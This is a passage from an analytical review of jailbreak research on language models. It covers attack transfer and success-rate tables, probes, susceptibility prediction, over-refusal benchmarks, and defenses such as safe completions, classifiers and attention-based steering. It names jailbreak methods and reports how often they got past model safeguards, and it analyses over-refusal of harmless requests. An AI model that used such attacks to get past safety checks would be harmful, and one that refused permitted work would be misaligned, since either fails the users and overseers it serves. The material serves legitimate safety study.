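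Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They built a set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes on the activation at each prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

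On new prompts from attacks they had been trained on, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. The researchers next took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. This can happen if a feature that accompanies success in the training attacks accompanies failure in the new one. Accuracy was consistently higher for Ministral 8B, which, according to the researchers, had no explicit safety training.

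Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but their probes may instead have learned to recognize the attack method. On one model, the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median method succeeded 26% of the time. A probe that identified the method could therefore predict success fairly well without detecting why any jailbreak works, but it would fail on new methods. As with the probes that had learned the phrasing of harmful datasets, poor generalization may be due more to the probe than to the model. The researchers caution that universal features may exist that their probes could not find.

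Attack success rates on newer models don't have this problem. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested two attacks that rely on access to one model's internals and can then transfer to other models. The table shows their success rates, in percent, for single and repeated attempts.

| Model | Adaptive, single | Adaptive, repeated | DSN, single | DSN, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.3 | 100 | 79.3 | 93 |
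| Llama 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 85.7 | 97 |
| Llama 3 | 84.9 | 100 | 18.3 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7 | 100 | 88.0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 9 | 11.0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9 | 44 | 1.7 | 2 |

Llama 2 resisted the adaptive attack almost completely but failed against DSN, while Llama 3 did the reverse, so testing only one attack would have given the wrong ranking of the two models for the other. Comparisons with GPT-3.5 were more consistent, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both did far better than it against both attacks. But the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 2% with repeated DSN attempts and 44% with the adaptive attack, so the first result would have been a poor predictor of the second.

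### Predicting susceptibility from a model's answers

A company that cannot run every attack on every model may want to predict a new model's resistance from its similarity to models already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this with 82 models from 24 providers. They sent each model the final messages of 2,622 adversarial conversations and collected about 215,000 responses. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the study includes more recent proprietary systems than most research on transfer.

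The researchers did not need access to activations. A separate program turned each response into a vector that represents its content, and they measured the distance between two models as

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / √m

Here μ₁ and μ₂ contain the two models' response vectors for the same m prompts. Two models are close if they give similar answers. The researchers used these distances to place the models on an eight-dimensional map, then predicted a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the other models.

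They tested how well the predictions identified the most susceptible quarter of the models. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 prompts per model, the map alone scored 0.87. Adding the share of those prompts that had worked raised the score to 0.94.

Resemblance to other models added little to that last figure, however, because counting successes directly did nearly as well with 50 prompts. Resemblance helped most with very few prompts. With five, the map scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting successes. The combined method gave the map 83% of the weight with one prompt and 16% with 50.

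With harmful prompts, some of this success is close to circular. Refusals look different from compliant responses, so the map partly reflects how often each model refuses, which is almost the same as the susceptibility it is used to predict. More interestingly, responses to prompts labeled harmless predicted susceptibility about as well as responses to a typical harmful category did. Helm, Liu and Yang suggest that the map captures a model's general way of behaving. That would be evidence that ordinary behavior carries over to adversarial conditions, although the harmless prompts came from the same adversarial collection and may not resemble everyday questions.

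A prediction that works across 79 very different models (the researchers left three out of this part) can still fail for a particular one, because a personality prompt can change how well a model resists jailbreaks even when it doesn't change how the model responds to direct harmful requests. A careful model is more likely than a careless one to resist jailbreaks, but the extra caution a cue produces may not withstand them, as with DeepSeek 3.2 after the mental health disclosure.

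Helm and colleagues also tested whether defenses transfer. They chose the example of an attack and a refusal that worked best on a given model, then placed it before each prompt. Measured by a list of refusal phrases, examples chosen on a similar model reduced attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 points for examples chosen on another model from the same provider. When a language model judged the answers instead, this advantage shrank to about one point. By the phrase list, the defense also reduced compliance with harmless prompts from 73% to 41%, so the transferred effect was largely a greater readiness to refuse.

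### Shallow safeguards or shared concepts

One explanation for why jailbreaks transfer is that developers give different models similar, shallow safeguards, such as refusals tied to surface features. If so, a jailbreak that gets around one model's safeguards can get around another's for the same reason, and better safety training should stop it.

Another explanation is that jailbreaks may transfer because they exploit useful abilities that all capable models share, such as playing a character, following an expert's argument or completing a piece of code. The link with similarity on harmless prompts supports this explanation, as does the greater transfer of persona prompts. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, also found that an attack called CodeAttacker was among those whose success was spread most evenly across models. That would fit too if the attack exploits the ability to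 read code, as its name suggests, since nearly all models learn to read code but few learn any particular cipher well.

Angell and colleagues favor this second explanation. They describe transfer as a consequence of similar representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training", and they recommend separate safety classifiers outside the model. Their evidence better supports the claim that similar representations lead to transfer than the claim that transfer isn't a byproduct of safety training. A model can understand the concept an attack exploits and still refuse. Llama 3.1 8B presumably understands the roleplay jailbreak as well as Qwen2.5 7B does, yet it usually refused. Qwen learned to refuse with no reported loss of its ability to play characters.

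Resistance to the roleplay prompt in that case depended on safety training, not just on ordinary good behavior. Angell said that when students train only on the teacher's harmless answers, without examples of refusal, their safeguards break down. The example covers only one jailbreak, and Angell declined to draw broad conclusions from it.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Shared concepts give an attack the same route into many models, and its success depends on how well each model's safeguards cover that route. *SoK* similarly attributes transfer to regions of internal space that many models share and that safety training has not covered. It warns that attackers can develop jailbreaks on advanced models and use them on weaker ones.

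A cleaner experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model and give each a different kind of safety training. The copies would begin with the same concepts, so any jailbreak that worked on only some of them would have to depend on the safety training. If the same jailbreaks worked on every copy, even those trained on reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases, the shared concepts would be the more likely cause. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model, and the closest evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

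## Whether refusing harmless requests buys resistance to attack

A developer might accept some mistaken refusals if they made a model harder to misuse. People who describe this trade-off may mean that models that refuse more harmless requests also resist more attacks, or that making a particular model more cautious makes it harder to attack. Either could be true without the other. For example, a company that invests heavily in safety might build models that over-refuse and also resist jailbreaks, but for unrelated reasons. Over-refusal and resistance would then be correlated across models, but making another company's model refuse more harmless requests would not make it more resistant.

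The threshold model described earlier predicts that if models differ mainly in their refusal threshold (c), those that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. They will refuse fewer harmless ones if the models differ mainly in discrimination (d').

### Thirty-two models on OR-Bench

Cui and colleagues measured how often 32 models from 2023 and 2024 refused the harmless prompts in Hard-1K and the roughly 600 harmful prompts in OR-Bench. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, so models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. This suggests that the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

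Across successive versions of the same model, refusals of harmless and harmful prompts often rose or fell together. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of Hard-1K in its March 2023 version and 13% in its January 2024 version, but the later version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% of Hard-1K and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88%, while refusals of harmful prompts also rose considerably. The GPT-4 models were an exception, since they refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo and many more harmful ones.

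Part of the pattern arises because Hard-1K was built from prompts that models had previously refused, which inflates the refusal rates of the most cautious models. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this for the Claude models and recommend the full set of 80,000 prompts as a better guide to normal use.

The result also doesn't measure how models behave under attack, because the harmful prompts are plain requests with no roleplay, encoding or other jailbreak. They are the rewrites that OR-Bench's voting models did not accept as harmless. Models ranked almost identically on these prompts and on AdvBench (a correlation of 0.991), so the set is a good measure of how models treat plain harmful requests. But refusals of such requests can disappear under attack, as DeepSeek 3.2's did under the jailbreak in Yildirim's experiment.

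Cui and colleagues also tested this trade-off within single models by adding a system prompt that told the model to be both helpful and safe. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and around 55 points more of the harmless ones. These approximate figures imply that d' stayed near 1.4 while c fell from 0.4 to about −1.2, so the instruction lowered the threshold for refusing but barely changed how well the model separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral Large, where refusals rose by around 20 points on harmful prompts and around 10 on harmless ones.

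Methods designed to stop jailbreaks had a similar drawback. Cui and colleagues applied several of them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and most increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Showing the model worked examples of refusal produced the most refusals of both.

### A rank correlation from AgentHarm

Yildirim's results allow a small version of the comparison using a real jailbreak. The table ranks the eight models by how often they refused benign tasks and by their harm scores under the jailbreak, both measured without a user bio. Rank 1 is the highest refusal rate or harm score, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

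| Model | Benign tasks refused | Rank | Harm score under jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 1 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 2 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 3.5 | 13.1 | 6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4% | 3.5 | 23.7 | 3 |
| GPT 5-mini | 1.1% | 5.5 | 13.2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1% | 5.5 | 22.8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 7 | 85.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 8 | 55.9 | 2 |

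Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference D between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1))

Models that refused more benign tasks tended to do less harm under the jailbreak. With n = 8 and squared rank differences that add up to 153, Spearman's ρ = 1 − 918/504 = −0.82, or −0.84 after correcting for ties.

If the eight models were independent, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But three come from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Google, and models from one company share training data and methods. Averaging each developer's models leaves four data points and a correlation of −0.8. A third of all random orderings of four points would produce a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

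The pattern is less clear within a company. GPT 5.2 refused ten times as many benign tasks as GPT 5-mini, yet its harm score under the jailbreak was 10.5 points higher. Opus 4.5 refused more benign tasks than Haiku 4.5 and had a slightly higher harm score. Across companies, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5-mini had nearly the same harm score, although Sonnet refused ten times as many benign tasks.

Harm scores also depend on ability. A weak agent that never refused would score low because it could not finish the tasks. Refusals under the jailbreak largely avoid this problem, and they still correlate strongly with benign refusals, at 0.89, so ability is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. This comparison does not remove the influence of shared developers, and Yildirim used only one, well-known jailbreak.

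The user bios provide a better test within a model, because the same model answered the same tasks with and without them. If refusing more benign tasks made models more resistant to attack, the models whose benign refusals rose most between no bio and the disclosure should also have had the largest drops in harm score under the jailbreak. The correlation between the two changes is only 0.41, which could easily be chance with eight models. Opus 4.5 refused 32 more benign tasks and its harm score fell by 2.8 points, while Gemini 3 Flash refused two more and its score fell by 12.1. Opus had little room to improve because its score started at only 5.8, but that is also a reason to doubt that its additional refusals were useful.

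### Reasoning about a policy and limiting the answer

OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to improve how a model decides whether to refuse. Developers first train the model on examples in which it reasons about the relevant safety policy before answering, then reward answers that follow the policy. When OpenAI introduced the method in 2024, it reported that its o-series reasoning models had become both more resistant to jailbreaks and less prone to over-refusal, which lowering the threshold for refusal could not achieve.

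Reasoning might help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones because the model can collect more evidence than its first impression provides, for instance by decoding an obscured request or checking it against an exception in the policy. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d') grows with the square root of the number of independent, equally good pieces of evidence, so four pieces would give twice the d' of one. Steps in a chain of reasoning are far from independent, so the real gain should be smaller.

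Reasoning without such training seems to help much less. For example, with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B still gave harmful help on most roleplay prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that deliberation improves safety. The paper examines how decisions to refuse emerge within a model's reasoning but leaves open how jailbreaks interact with that process.

A model trained to refuse must decide whether to answer fully or not at all, which is difficult when a question has both innocent and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by assessing its answers instead of the user's apparent intention. The reward falls with the severity of any unsafe content and rises with helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative.

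Suppose a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. A thief could ask the same question, and the model cannot tell the two apart. It could describe suspicious behavior and explain how to arrange the shelves, but leave out how to defeat a security tag. This would give the owner most of what they need while giving a thief little help. Mistaking an owner for a thief, or a thief for an owner, would then do less harm, even though the model is no better at distinguishing them.

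GPT-5 was safer on such dual-use questions than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. These questions have an ambiguous purpose, so the comparison does not show how well the method withstands jailbreaks. The method might also help against jailbreaks, because training that judges answers could teach a model to detect harm that the request conceals. Chua and colleagues found that some attacks hide the harm in a request but leave a signal of it in the answer.

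Safe completions also make refusal rates harder to interpret, because a count of refusals does not show whether a partial answer left out the dangerous part. Cui and colleagues call refusal a "false binary" for this reason. A useful test of GPT-5 or its successors has to grade how much harmful detail an answer contains and how much the answer helps an innocent user.

### Filters around the model

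A company can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers, one to check what the user writes and another to check what the model produces. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its first system refused an additional 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. The system resisted several kinds of jailbreak that had not been used to develop it.

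Such a system still has a threshold. The researchers chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look much more dangerous.

In the newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight probe of the model's activations examines all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused only 0.05% of queries, which means the classifier cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged. Human attackers found no universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that gets all eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The system increased compute use by 3.5%.

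These results show that a company can combine strong resistance with few false alarms. But a low false-alarm rate across all traffic can hide a high rate on one subject. If 0.1% of queries were about virology and a classifier wrongly blocked half of them, the overall rate could still be only 0.05%, but virologists would find the product nearly useless.

Anthropic explains in a post on Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards that it launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. It expected this to catch many harmless queries and accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

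This can be a reasonable choice even with a good classifier. Let p be the probability that a query is harmful. Blocking it costs less on average than answering when

p × (cost of a harmful answer) > (1 − p) × (cost of a mistaken block)

If a harmful answer is 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the company should block any query with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If one biology query in 50,000 is harmful, the company should block even an average biology query. With a better classifier, it could tell that most queries are much safer than average and answer them.

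Anthropic nevertheless reports very low rates of over-refusal in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' safety tests. The two statements are compatible because those rates are for prompts about the usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, whereas the biology blocks came from separate classifiers, though a user experiences both. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that an updated system prompt on Claude's website largely fixed this and some child safety problems. Like the classifiers, the system prompt is outside the model, so a developer who uses the model without it would not get the fix.

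### What a filter shows about the model

Anthropic's current pair of models, released in November 2026, makes the distinction between model and filter unusually clear. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for Mythos. If an attack fails on Fable but succeeds on Mythos, the safeguards stopped it, because the model's values are the same in both.

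The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared one model, so comparing them shows how much the filter lowers performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A count of refusals might miss this loss, since the user may still get an answer from a weaker model.

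paddo also points out that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the model to which the safeguards had passed the request. The filter had thus recognized these requests as suspicious, and the fallback model answered them anyway. A success rate for the whole product would not separate the filter's performance from that of either model.

OpenAI has put more of its recent effort into the model itself. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Because OpenAI also surrounds the model with classifiers and monitoring, this gain is better evidence about the model than a result for the whole system would be.

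In the threshold model, going from 59% to 91.5% is a shift of 1.14 standard deviations. If a lower threshold explained all of it, a model that had refused 5% of harmless security questions would now refuse 31%, and one that had refused 1% would refuse 12%. Without refusal rates for such questions before and after the new training, we can't tell how much of OpenAI's gain came from better discrimination.

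In the system card, OpenAI describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The flag is an account-level cue, like the label on a teen account. Limiting the extra caution to flagged users can reduce the number of harmless requests refused, because most users keep the ordinary threshold and attacks are presumably more common in the flagged group. A security researcher flagged by mistake would still have more legitimate requests refused.

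### A defense that works while the model writes

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tried to improve both rates without retraining the model or adding a classifier. Their method monitors the model's attention while it writes. At each step, a model distributes its attention over earlier tokens, and the *entropy* of that distribution measures how widely it is spread:

H = −(sum of p × log p) / log K

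Here p is the share of attention each token receives and K is the number of tokens. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. With four tokens and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, H is 0.68.

Some prompts produce widely spread attention for harmless reasons, so TERM measures H while the model reads the prompt and uses it as a baseline. During the answer, it tracks how far H rises above this baseline, scales the difference by its typical size so far, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It keeps a running average of these numbers, C, so that a lasting rise counts for more than a brief one.

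The intervention acts on one layer, which normally adds an update R to each activation. TERM multiplies the update for recent tokens by ω:

h' = h + ωR, where ω = 1 − βC (but never below −1)

If β were 2, the update would be unchanged at C = 0, zero at C = 0.5, and reversed at half its original size at C = 0.75. The researchers don't give the model a refusal direction to follow, but when they checked Llama-3.1-8B afterward, its activations had moved toward refusal for harmful prompts and away from it for harmless ones.

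Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak, including roleplay, ciphers and translation, and measured over-refusal on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with no defense, with several existing defenses and with TERM. The paper does not report d' and c, which are calculated here from the averages in the table by counting every failed attack as a refusal.

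| Defense | Attack success | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 5.6% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| InferAligner | 28.1% | 19.5% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Surgical | 24.3% | 17.6% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| ROSE | 20.1% | 9.5% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| TERM | 3.0% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| TERM without the prompt baseline | 6.3% | 77.8% | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| TERM without the running average | 6.0% | 83.4% | 0.6 | −1.3 |

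InferAligner and TERM lowered the threshold for refusing by about the same amount. InferAligner did little else, so it stopped more attacks but also refused more than three times as many harmless prompts. TERM also made the model much better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which reduced both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts. HARC did the same through training. The last two rows show that attack success can be misleading. Without the prompt baseline or the running average, TERM still stopped about 94% of attacks, but the model was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than with no defense.

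Attack success also fell from 58.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 10.7% in Gemma-2-9B, and over-refusal fell in both. Other models benefited less. In Gemma3-4B, attack success fell from 57.3% to 36.7%, while over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. In Qwen3-14B, attack success fell from 27.3% to 20.9%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues count the Qwen3-14B result as an improvement because they subtract over-refusal from the share of attacks stopped, and that difference grew by about two points. But d' fell from 2.5 to 2.3, so the model had mostly become more cautious.

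TERM's best results may also overstate how well it detects harm. All the harmful requests in the test came inside jailbreaks, while the harmless ones were plain questions, so a method that reacted only to the jailbreak's unusual format would do well on both. The researchers chose which layer to monitor by looking for layers where attention separated harmful requests from grade-school math problems. Those differ in much more than harm, so this choice does not rule out that TERM is reacting to format. A stricter test would use the harmless counterparts that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote for their roleplay prompts. If TERM refused a harmless scene as readily as a harmful one in the same template, it would be much worse at telling them apart than its results suggest.

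Reacting to the format can be reasonable for ciphers, which people rarely use for innocent questions, but less so for fiction, which many people write. An attacker who knows about the defense could look for prompts that keep attention close to the baseline. Dang and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks, and attacks spread over several turns, to future work.

On the attacks tested, Llama-3.1-8B, with its original d' of 1.3, would have had to refuse about 72% of the harmless questions to bring attack success down to 3% by lowering its refusal threshold alone. With TERM, it refused 1.4%. Lowering the threshold does make a model more resistant to attack, but how many harmless requests it mistakenly refuses as a result depends on how well it already tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Improving that ability can reduce both successful attacks and mistaken refusals.
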